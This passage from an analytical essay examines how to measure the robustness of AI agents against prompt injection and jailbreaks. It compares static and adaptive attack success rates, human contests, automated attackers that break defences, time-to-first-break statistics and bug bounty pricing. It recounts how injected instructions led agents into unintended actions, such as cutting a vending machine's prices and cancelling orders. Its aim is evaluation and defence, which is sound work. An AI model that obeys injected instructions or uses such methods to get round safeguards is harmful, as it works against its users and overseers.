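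The next table gives the share of scenarios in which a static attack and an adaptive attack succeeded against two models. The static attack was a single template from a public benchmark, and the adaptive attack was a search program with up to 800 tries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
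| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static test cannot show whether a defence works on GPT-5 Mini, because the attack success rate is already 0% without one. A developer could add a filter that does nothing, run the test and truthfully report that no attack succeeded.

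Part of the difference between the static and adaptive columns comes from the number of tries. Depending on the defence, the program needed a median of 13 to 46 tries to break a scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 38 to 110 against GPT-5 Mini. These medians leave out the scenarios it failed to break, so they make the defences look weaker than they were.

PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard on, compared with 74% without it. An agent that does nothing would resist every attack, so buyers should ask for both the attack success rate and the task completion rate.

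The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take, so they gave the attackers generous computing resources. This is the right test for a claim that a defence is robust, but it is less informative about residual risk, because a defence that raises the number of tries an attack needs from ten to 100 may put off many criminals and still count as broken. Most of the experiments also tested one defence at a time, whereas vendors usually combine several. The researchers report that stacking filters did not solve the problem in their tests, but they accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers.

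More than 500 people also attacked some of the same defences in a contest. Together they broke all 29 of the scenarios that both the contest and the search program covered, while the program broke 69%. The comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of people could each start afresh with their own ideas, while the program ran once. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the program did.

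Participants defeated every challenge in the contest, but success rates per submission were often low. With MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model. Some rates were also hard to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped attackers that much. Participants chose which challenges to enter, so different people may have attacked the two versions. They also scored more points for shorter prompts, which gave anyone with a working attack a reason to shorten it and submit it again.

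### A contest between people and 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest held soon afterwards, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email in 18 of them, wrote code in 15, and worked through a graphical interface in eight. Participants knew what the agent was doing and exactly which harmful action they had to cause, but not which model they were attacking, because the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order.

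An attack counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The second condition lowered the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only 8.5% of attempts counted as successful.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% was the highest rate of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 17 times as often per attempt as attacks on Opus, but in less than three times as many scenarios.

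The choice of denominator made a large difference here too. Participants could look at an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts as the denominator, which seems the better choice because it counts failed attacks that participants didn't submit.

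They also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The few that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. Replaying attacks written for weak models is therefore a poor test of a strong one. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had first broken, because the model's answers vary between runs.

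Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers know less about an agent's task and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their outer filters. That is reasonable for attackers as skilled as the participants, but OpenAI showed a few months later that the bound does not hold for more skilled ones.

### The attacker sets the number

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its automated attacker, by having it attack a group of other models while they learned to resist. In July 2026, OpenAI reported testing GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on an in-house copy of the contest's scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

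The comparison is not entirely fair to the human attackers. OpenAI took scenarios for which people had written attacks, removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. GPT-Red could try drafts on GPT-5.1 before submitting a final version, whereas people may have written some of the original attacks against other models. Such practice makes a large difference. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without access to the target, and much better once it could practise. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped. OpenAI adds that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

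The result still holds for a buyer. GPT-5.1 was the same model in every comparison, but its failure rate was 13% or 84% depending on who attacked it. In the graphical test with extended thinking, Opus 4.5's failure rate within 200 tries had also risen, from 0% to 78.6%, when Anthropic used the stronger version of Shade.

The most systematic evidence comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026). In each attack, 16 copies of a model worked together and shared notes on what they had tried. Each copy could make 20 tries, for a total of 320 per scenario. The researchers changed only the attacking model. The next table shows how many of 100 scenarios each attacker broke.

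| Attacking model | Tries per scenario | Gemini 3.8 Flash broken | Gemini 4 Argon broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 66 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 90 | 34 |

If Google had only had its three weaker attackers, it could have reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in 100 scenarios, with up to 150 tries in each. By the rule of three, an outsider would then have put the true rate of successful attacks below 3% of scenarios. That bound would have held only for attackers no better than those three. The strongest attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios with the same number of tries and in 34% with its full budget.

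The zero success rates are slightly less certain than they look. In another comparison in the paper, Argon's resistance to Gemini 3.8 Flash is 99.1% instead of 100%, which cannot come from a single run over exactly 100 scenarios. Two models from other companies, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, also broke Argon in about 3% of scenarios. The large difference between Argon and every other attacker remains.

Two design choices probably raised the success rates. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google places around its models. They also gave the attackers harmless goals, such as making an agent record a health reading when its user had asked it to book a tutoring session. A model may recognise a harmful action and refuse it even after an injected instruction has misled it, so harmless goals remove that protection. The researchers chose harmless goals to test whether a model can tell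 its user's instructions from a stranger's. They argue that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into something harmful.

A smaller experiment suggests how much such conditions matter. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, the method broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 89% of scenarios in the main set-up, within 150 tries. On a public benchmark, with Google's outer defences on and only 25 tries, it broke the same model in six of 80 scenarios, or 7.5%. The benchmark, goals, defences and budget all changed at once, so the results don't show which mattered most.

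### Why a low rate may not mean low risk

Benchmarks lose their value as models improve. Anthropic has retired the benchmark Gray Swan built from its competition with 1.8 million attacks, because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Kurakin and colleagues write that recent Gemini models now fail on fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the later contest. Those low scores show progress against the attacks people wrote in 2025, but Argon's losses to a copy of itself show that this progress doesn't extend to stronger attackers.

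A model can also do well because it was trained against the same attacker used to test it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model as its user and tries to override the developer's instructions, instead of hiding text in an email or web page. The figure is an average over attempts in settings that OpenAI had kept out of training, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Other tests of GPT-5.6 gave very different results.

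| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections (Sol) | 0.05% of attempts |
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest | 0% |
| GPT-Red on the copy of that contest | Below 4% |
| Newer Gray Swan benchmark, one try (Sol) | 3.1% |
| Newer Gray Swan benchmark, 15 tries (Sol) | 20.0% |
| Hardest GPT-Red attacks and settings, kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

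The Gray Swan results come from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and reports only 2.0% within 15 tries for its own Opus 5. Anthropic tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. Outsiders should therefore be a little wary of the ranking, but OpenAI's own results vary just as widely. The last row comes from OpenAI, which kept the more successful half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks for evaluation and also tested whole kinds of task that GPT-5.6 had not seen in training. Some of the failures in that row may be grading errors. Even so, a reader who saw only the 0.05% would think much too highly of the model.

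Outsiders can rarely repeat these tests. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it, and Kurakin and colleagues complain that almost nobody who builds an adaptive attacker shares the code or the model. The only open attacker they could reproduce broke two of 80 scenarios on an older Gemini model. Secrecy is sensible, but it means that each developer tests its models against its own private attacker. A developer could keep its attacker unpublished and still let a trusted evaluator run it on other companies' models, which would at least make the success rates comparable.

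Test scenarios also leave out much of the real deployment, which can make attackers' success rates higher or lower than they would be in practice. Anthropic expects lower rates in practice than in its graphical test, where the agent always came across the injection and the attacker had practised on the same scenarios. An ordinary criminal usually can't rehearse against the target, and repeated failures may expose the attempt. But GPT-Red carried out something close to a real attack. OpenAI gave it a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

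The most encouraging result with safeguards on is for Opus 5 in a web browser. Professional red teamers succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without additional safeguards, and in none with auto mode, which checks both incoming text and the agent's actions. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attackers had only ten tries per scenario, and zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%. Anthropic describes attackers who refine their attacks by interacting with the model, but does not say whether these red teamers could practise against auto mode. If they couldn't, the test of the safeguards was closer to a static one.

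A buyer also can't assume that a model that resists attacks in one setting will resist them in another. In the coding test with extended thinking, Shade succeeded about equally often against Claude Sonnet 5 (0.31% of attempts) and Claude Mythos 5 (0.45%). In the browser test without safeguards, its success rate was 0.93% against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, more than 30 times as high.

### What effort figures add

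If a developer reports only "a 2% success rate", readers can't tell whether attackers succeed in one of every 50 tries or in one of every 50 scenarios after weeks of trying. Reporting the number of tries, a measure of effort, would clear up part of this. Opus 5's 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark, for example, is for 15 tries with attacks that people had already written. It doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed if they could send 1,000 messages and revise them along the way.

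Success rates at several budgets are more useful than a rate at just one, because they show whether the attacker was still making progress. In the tests of the 12 defences, the search program usually stopped gaining after 100 to 200 of its 800 tries, so giving it 8,000 would probably have changed little. Argon was still breaking new scenarios when its budget ran out, so its 34% success rate against itself is a minimum for that attacker, and nobody knows how high the rate would have gone with a larger budget.

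The way the success rate grows can also be a sign of learning. If Argon had kept breaking scenarios at the pace of its first 150 tries, it would have broken 26% by the 320th, and differences between scenarios would lower that expected figure. The actual figure was 34%, which suggests that later tries were better than earlier ones, although with 100 scenarios luck could explain some of the gap. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation gives 90%, which matches the actual figure. The tries may still not have been independent, because learning raises the figure and differences between scenarios lower it, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

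A count of tries leaves out the work that went into the attacker beforehand. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as it used for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. Experience gained during a test also matters. When Kurakin and colleagues let Argon add each successful strategy to a shared list that started empty, it broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95% of scenarios within 150 tries. When the list had to stay empty, it broke the model in 65%.

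Hours and GPU hours could fill this gap if developers tied them to a particular attacker and result. OpenAI's figure of 700,000 GPU hours of automated search would be far more useful to outsiders if it came with the success rates after the first 70,000 hours and at the end. The developer would also need to state how capable the attacking model was, whether it could practise on the target, and whether it carried lessons from one scenario to the next. Even an exact count of tries needs a description of the attacker, because Argon's 16 copies did more with 150 tries than 16 copies of a weaker model.

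## How long skilled testers need for a first break

Effort can be measured in attempts for an automated attack, but working time is usually a better measure for human testers. Suppose two vendors each report 1,000 hours of red teaming. Testers found a universal jailbreak in hour 3 for the first product and in hour 900 for the second. The second product took 300 times as long to break, even though both vendors report the same total.

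Time to first break is the working time a given tester needs to find the first attack of a stated severity. Outsiders can use it to estimate what a break would cost an attacker. If a skilled tester costs $200 an hour, a jailbreak that takes seven hours costs $1,400 to develop, which many criminals could afford, while one that takes 900 hours costs $180,000.

### Tests that end without a break

Testers often run out of time before they find anything. Statisticians call such a result censored, and it gives only a lower limit on the time that particular team needs for a first break. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak, so its team would have needed more than 74 hours, but nobody knows how much more. The 1,000 hours in Anthropic's bounty were split among participants, so they give a much shorter lower limit for each one.

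In an invented example, five similar teams attack the same product separately.

| Team | Hours worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Break |
| B | 15 | Break |
| C | 20 | Stopped without a break |
| D | 30 | Break |
| E | 40 | Stopped without a break |

The three successful teams took 17 hours on average, but that figure is too low because it leaves out the two teams that worked a combined 60 hours without a break. Averaging all five gives 22 hours, which is still too low because it counts C and E as if they had succeeded when they stopped. Under the constant-rate model, the right estimate is the total working time divided by the number of breaks, or 111/3 = 37 hours. With only three breaks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 180 hours.

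The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, doesn't require a constant rate of breaks. For each break, it takes the share of the remaining teams that have still not succeeded after it, then multiplies those shares together. A's break leaves four of five teams, and B's leaves three of those four. C then stops without a break, which doesn't change the estimate but leaves only two teams working, and D's break leaves one of them. The estimated chance of a product lasting 30 hours is therefore 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 30%, so about 70% of such teams would break it by then. A simple count gives 60%, or three teams in five, but counting C as a failure means assuming it would still have had nothing after ten more hours.

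Both methods assume that a team's reason for stopping is unrelated to how close it was to a break. If C stopped because it had run out of ideas, it would probably have needed longer than the others, so the estimates would make the product look weaker than it is. A fixed schedule avoids this problem. The European standard EN 17640, described in iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), sets the evaluators' skill levels and the estimated work for each task in advance. Every team then stops at a planned time, but if it has found no break, that time is still only a lower limit on how long a break would take.

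*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same statistics to AI agents, with attack plans in place of hours. The researchers' program tries to get an agent to carry out a harmful task over a conversation. It tries up to ten plans per task, with up to ten turns each, and stops at the first success. The researchers then add up the share of tasks broken within one plan, within two, and so on up to ten. If two agents each give way on half the tasks, the first always on the first plan and the second always on the tenth, their totals are 5 and 0.5, though the ordinary success rate is 50% for both.

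### Measuring effort instead of time

The idea of measuring security this way is more than thirty years old. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues complained that the security ratings of the day, such as the US government's Orange Book levels, described how carefully developers had built a system, so a higher rating could not show that the system would resist attack better in use. A higher count of red-teaming hours can't show that either.

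They proposed to treat the effort E that an attacker needs for the next breach as a random quantity, and to describe a system by

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that it survives an effort of e. They chose effort over calendar time because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort was to include money, elapsed time, and the attacker's skill and experience, including anything learned by practising on a different system.

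Littlewood and colleagues did not know what shape R(e) would take. The chance of success per hour should fall as attackers continue, because they presumably try their most promising ideas first, but it should also rise as they learn from their failures. If the two effects cancel, the constant-rate model may be a fair approximation. R(e) may also never reach zero, because some systems would withstand unlimited effort. The average time to first break would then be infinite, but a vendor could still report a reassuring or alarming average from the teams that succeeded.

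*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment with "tame" attackers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Thirteen people, mostly computer engineering students, attacked a network of 22 workstations that others were using for ordinary work. Nine attackers restarted a workstation in a mode that gave them full control of it, and seven extended this control to the whole system. About two thirds of the methods were standard ones that the attackers seem to have already known. Almost half of the reports arrived in the first days of the seven-week experiment.

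The researchers had trouble measuring effort. They chose students with similar expertise because they didn't know how to combine skill and time into one number. They also depended on the attackers' own reports, which were inconsistent. Some attackers reported two attacks where others reported one, and some announced an attack but never reported how it ended. The researchers set no end date at first because they feared a deadline would distort behaviour, but they had to announce one when activity faded.

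AI developers still rely on testers to report how long a jailbreak took. In the tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's jailbreak filters, participants reported how long they had spent developing each jailbreak they submitted. One person may leave out an evening spent thinking about the problem, while another may include a night when a script ran unattended.

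Two members of the Chalmers group, Jonsson and Olovsson, later timed intrusions more systematically. *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996) describes their experiment, in which undergraduates attacked a computer network while the researchers continuously recorded their activity. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) divides an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system and seldom succeed except by luck. They then try standard attacks and succeed much more often. When these run out, they have to invent new ones, and success becomes rare again.

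In the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as the constant-rate model predicts. This is the best evidence for using that model on human attackers, but it covers only one phase. A well-defended AI product has presumably already blocked the standard attacks, so its testers spend most of their time inventing new ones. A breach rate measured in the standard phase would be a poor guide to how long that invention takes.

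### Points for skill, knowledge and access

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, gives an attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment that the attacker needs. It adds these points up into an "attack potential". Its current handbook for evaluators is the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

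The next table gives the point ranges for three of them, taken from a presentation by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices. Smart cards have their own version of the scale, in which evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of using it.

| Factor | General scale | Smart cards, finding | Smart cards, using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 to 19 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 10 |
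| Expertise | 0 to 8 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 to 11 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |

On the general scale, an attack that takes more than six months scores 19 points for time. An attack that requires several kinds of expert and the most closely guarded knowledge of the product also scores 19, for expertise and knowledge together. How the scale weighs months against experts is a matter of judgement, so a total shouldn't be read as a measurement of effort. But evaluators who use the scale have to state who the attacker was and what they knew, which AI vendors often leave out when they report hours.

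The time scale would need changing for AI models because its lowest range covers attacks that take less than a week, and experts have broken some of the best-defended models in less than a working day.

### UK AISI's timings

The best-known timings for AI models come from UK AISI, whose testers look for universal jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert work on the first system and over seven hours on the second. UK AISI still found one in every system it had tested, and these jailbreaks extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

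The next table adds two sources. Davies's talk on his team's work at UK AISI, *State of Jailbreaks*, gives approximate times for two kinds of request on one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a time for hacking requests.

| System | Kind of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system in the comparison | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
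| One model in Davies's talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, before release | Hacking | 6 hours |

Within one model, the time to a first break differs between kinds of request almost as much as it does between the two generations. Davies attributes the difference between requests to companies' dedicated work on a narrow set of biological requests. A buyer who hears that a model "takes hours to jailbreak" therefore needs to know for which requests. Davies also reports that recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break.

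The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the rise from minutes to hours "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The second system was probably harder to break, but the size of the difference is uncertain because there is only one time for each system. Under the constant-rate model, if the two systems were equally hard to break on average, the second would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in about one of every 43 comparisons. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from just over 1 to about 1,600.

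The two times also measure different work. Breaking the first system meant finding and applying a publicly known attack, while breaking the second required inventing one. In Jonsson and Olovsson's terms, the first system was broken in the standard phase and the second in the innovative phase. The comparison is good evidence that the second developer had made progress by closing off the known attacks. It doesn't show that inventing an attack had become 40 times harder, because nobody measured how long it took to invent one against the first system.

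The six hours UK AISI took to jailbreak GPT-5.5 apply to a version whose safeguards OpenAI updated before release. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request the company supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. UK AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI provided for that check had a configuration problem. Other outside testers' serious hacking jailbreaks no longer worked on the final version, but this shows only that it blocked attacks OpenAI already knew about. The time needed to find a new jailbreak in the released product is unknown.

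The six-hour result concerned hacking and the seven-hour result concerned biology, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had weakened. I found no newer comparison between generations in the list of research posts on UK AISI's blog up to 23 November 2026. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that UK AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours.

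If one skilled team with good access can break a leading system in less than a day, a thousand hours in which a vendor's mixed crowd of testers found no break may reflect the testers' limits more than the system's strength. A vendor that claims its product is newer and stronger than the ones UK AISI timed could support the claim by giving a comparable team the same access and publishing how long that team took.

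### What the hours leave out

The severity of a break must be stated because testers use different thresholds. UK AISI looks for answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an answer if it scores at least half as high as one from an unprotected model. FAR.AI requires a universal jailbreak to succeed on more than 75% of the harmful requests in one subject area. The same tester could reach these thresholds at different times on the same model.

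Reported times also leave out the testers' earlier practice. UK AISI's seven hours don't include the months its testers had spent breaking earlier models, and it expects that a novice would need far longer. Experience carries over directly when an old attack still works, as UK AISI's attacks on o3 did on ChatGPT agent. Growing experience also makes trends hard to interpret. Davies notes that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have improved. If testers become twice as fast between two models but take seven hours to break each one, the second model's safeguards are stronger. An evaluator could separate changes in tester skill from changes in safeguards by giving both models to new testers of similar skill, with half of them starting on each model.

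Privileged access, like UK AISI's when it attacked ChatGPT agent, probably also shortens the time. Smart card evaluators have the same problem when they practise on "open samples", cards whose secrets they already know. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has published guidance that includes rules for rating attacks developed this way. The published AI timings have no such rules, so readers can't convert UK AISI's hours into the time a criminal would need. They can treat those hours as a cautious estimate, which suits a regulator who has to consider attackers with stolen documents or a helper inside the company.

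The largest omission from time to first break is probably what happens afterward. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that some vulnerabilities, once found, allow many further breaches with little effort, so breaches arrive in clusters. Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours to invent and ten minutes to apply. If the inventor shares it and 100 people use it, the total time, including the invention, is about 24 hours, or 14 minutes per use. The average time per attack has fallen by a factor of 30, but the time to first break is still seven hours. This is why the smart card scale scores finding and using an attack separately. For an AI product, a buyer would also want to know how quickly the vendor notices and blocks a jailbreak that is spreading.

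Automation makes hours an unreliable unit, because a tester who spends ten minutes starting a program that then runs for ten hours could honestly report either figure. In the Chalmers pilot, one password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on 22 workstations and found seven passwords. It used about 528 hours of machine time but probably took the attacker very little work. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems.

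One solution is to report the cost of a break in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak with their toolkit, which combines known tricks at random. They ran 1,000 random combinations against each of four models, covering hacking and weapons of mass harm. They estimated the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so these results are censored, and FAR.AI correctly reports them as lower limits. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost at more than $14,000.

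The price of a break, like the hours it takes, depends heavily on the attacker's skill. Timm and colleagues also tried 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance. The share that worked as universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even with this guidance, none worked on the other two models.

But the toolkit leaves out adaptive attacks, so $14,000 is a lower limit only for attackers who use the same methods. That sum would pay for 70 hours of expert work at $200 an hour, and UK AISI needed only hours for some of its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI had blocked those particular attacks by the time FAR.AI tested the model, so the two results don't contradict each other. A skilled attacker who can invent a new attack might still jailbreak the model for much less than $14,000.

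## Bug bounties and outside testers

FAR.AI estimated the price of a jailbreak by running its own toolkit. A vendor can also let the public test that price by offering a reward for a jailbreak and seeing whether anyone claims it. Outsiders can learn more from the result than from a count of hours, because bounty hunters earn nothing unless they succeed, while testers on an hourly wage earn the same however hard they try. Hunters also choose their own methods, and those who think they know a way in have the most reason to take part.

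### An unclaimed reward as a price

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring security by the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability. The vendor can establish a lower limit by offering a fixed reward for every new vulnerability and repairing each one reported. Anyone who can find another for less than the reward profits by reporting it, so reports should keep arriving as long as such vulnerabilities remain. Once the reports stop and the vendor has repaired every vulnerability it knows about, the cost to break must be at least the reward.

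If someone sells a working exploit for $4,000, the cost to break the product was at most $4,000, because a criminal could have bought the exploit for the same price. Schechter pointed out that a company could use such a sale to measure a rival's product without the rival's consent. The company would buy one exploit for less than the unclaimed reward on its own product, and a trusted third party would confirm the purchase. Customers would then know which product was harder to break, at least until the rival repaired the flaw.

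Schechter's example of a lower limit was RSA, a security company that offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its encryption system. That challenge was unusually easy to judge because contestants had to factor a large number, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. Deciding whether an AI model's answer is harmful enough to count as a jailbreak is much harder.

A high fixed reward is expensive while many flaws remain, so Schechter suggested starting low and raising it. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, described a hypothetical case in which the reward starts at $100, rises by a dollar an hour and drops back to $100 after each report. After 14 days without a report, it reaches $436. (Ozment wrote a dollar a day, but his totals require a dollar an hour.) The vendor then releases the product and restarts the reward at $250. Hunters find four flaws, and after 32 days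 without another report, the vendor can advertise an unclaimed reward of $1,018. But a competitor that runs no bounty cites the four flaws as evidence of careless programming, and the vendor's sales collapse. Ozment considered this damage to reputation one of the scheme's basic weaknesses.

### One prize and ten hunters

Suppose a vendor offers $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak of its agent, and capable hunters could earn $100 an hour doing other work. A hunter working alone breaks even if the search takes 200 hours on average. If the prize stays unclaimed, and hunters judge their chances correctly, a universal jailbreak must take more than 200 hours to find. Two hundred hours is nearly 30 times the seven hours UK AISI needed for the stronger system in its comparison.

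Competition between hunters can weaken this conclusion considerably. Suppose a jailbreak actually takes 50 hours of continuous work, which costs a hunter $5,000 in lost wages. If ten equally good hunters start at the same time and the vendor pays only the first to report, each has a one in ten chance of winning, so the expected reward is $2,000. A hunter who expects nine rivals should therefore not bother. If all ten reason this way, the prize goes unclaimed, although a criminal who wants the jailbreak for private use could develop it for $5,000. With N hunters, a prize of R and an hourly wage of w, the unclaimed prize shows only that the work takes more than

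R / (w × N)

hours, which is 20 hours here instead of 200.

This is a pessimistic case, because nine of the ten hunters would lose all their work. Under the constant-rate model, each hour of searching has the same chance of winning the $20,000 whether or not anyone else is searching, as long as hunters hear immediately when someone claims the prize, so the limit stays at 200 hours. Jailbreaks probably fall between these two cases, since some come from a lucky idea and others from days of continuous work.

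The vendor can help outsiders by reporting how many people searched and for how long. If the ten hunters spent 100 hours each without finding a break, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one break per 330 hours, which at their wage is an average cost of at least $33,000 per break. This bound doesn't depend on what the hunters believed about their chances. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether hundreds of people tried for an unclaimed prize or nobody did.

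### When the price misleads

Schechter's argument holds only if enough capable people know about the reward and have time to pursue it. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the community around Gray Swan's contests grew to about 15,000 people. The top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking agents requires more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. A reward may therefore go unclaimed because the few people who could win it are busy with other work.

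The reward also has to be worth more to a hunter than anything else they could do with the flaw. According to Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006), Russian hackers sold a Windows exploit to any buyer for $4,000. Six such sales would bring in $24,000, more than a $20,000 prize.

One flaw may also work against many victims. Ozment reasoned that an unclaimed reward shows a product to be safe only for information whose total value across all customers is less than the reward. In the earlier example, a successful attack on the mail agent cost its user $5,000. An attacker who could keep all of that would need only five victims to make more than the $20,000 reward. Ozment added that criminals often struggle to turn access into money and also risk prosecution, so a smaller reward may still be their best offer.

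A dishonest bug hunter can take the reward and then sell the flaw before the vendor fixes it. Schechter had counted on people buying exploits cheaply and reporting them to the vendor for a profit, so he wanted vendors to accept anonymous reports. Ozment thought that Schechter dismissed the danger of resale too readily. He proposed that vendors withhold part of the reward if attackers use the flaw before the fix is ready, but accepted that this would not solve the problem completely.

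The rules must also cover the attacks that matter. OpenAI rewards a prompt injection if the researcher shows "a realistic attack path that could result in unintended user data exposure". Text that a landlord plants in an apartment listing to change a recommendation would apparently not qualify, because it exposes no data. If nobody claimed a reward under this rule, outsiders would learn something about data theft but nothing about biased recommendations.

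Finally, hunters have to trust whoever judges their reports. A vendor can save money by calling a report a duplicate or grading it as minor, so Ozment wanted a third party to verify reports, rank their severity and hold the prize money in advance. If hunters expect the vendor to reject valid reports, they will stay away, and outsiders may take the lack of reports as a sign that the system is secure.

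### Evidence from software bounties

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of bounties for two web browsers. The average rewards in the next table are calculated from its totals.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Rewards paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average reward | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
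| Share of patched vulnerabilities that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

Vendors set bug bounty rewards, so the average reward is not a reliable measure of how hard a browser is to break. Firefox's average reward was more than twice Chrome's, but Firefox's programme paid fixed amounts, while Chrome's usually paid little and offered a chance of a much larger sum. Finifter and colleagues also found far more critical vulnerabilities in Firefox, which they attribute to a difference in the browsers' architecture.

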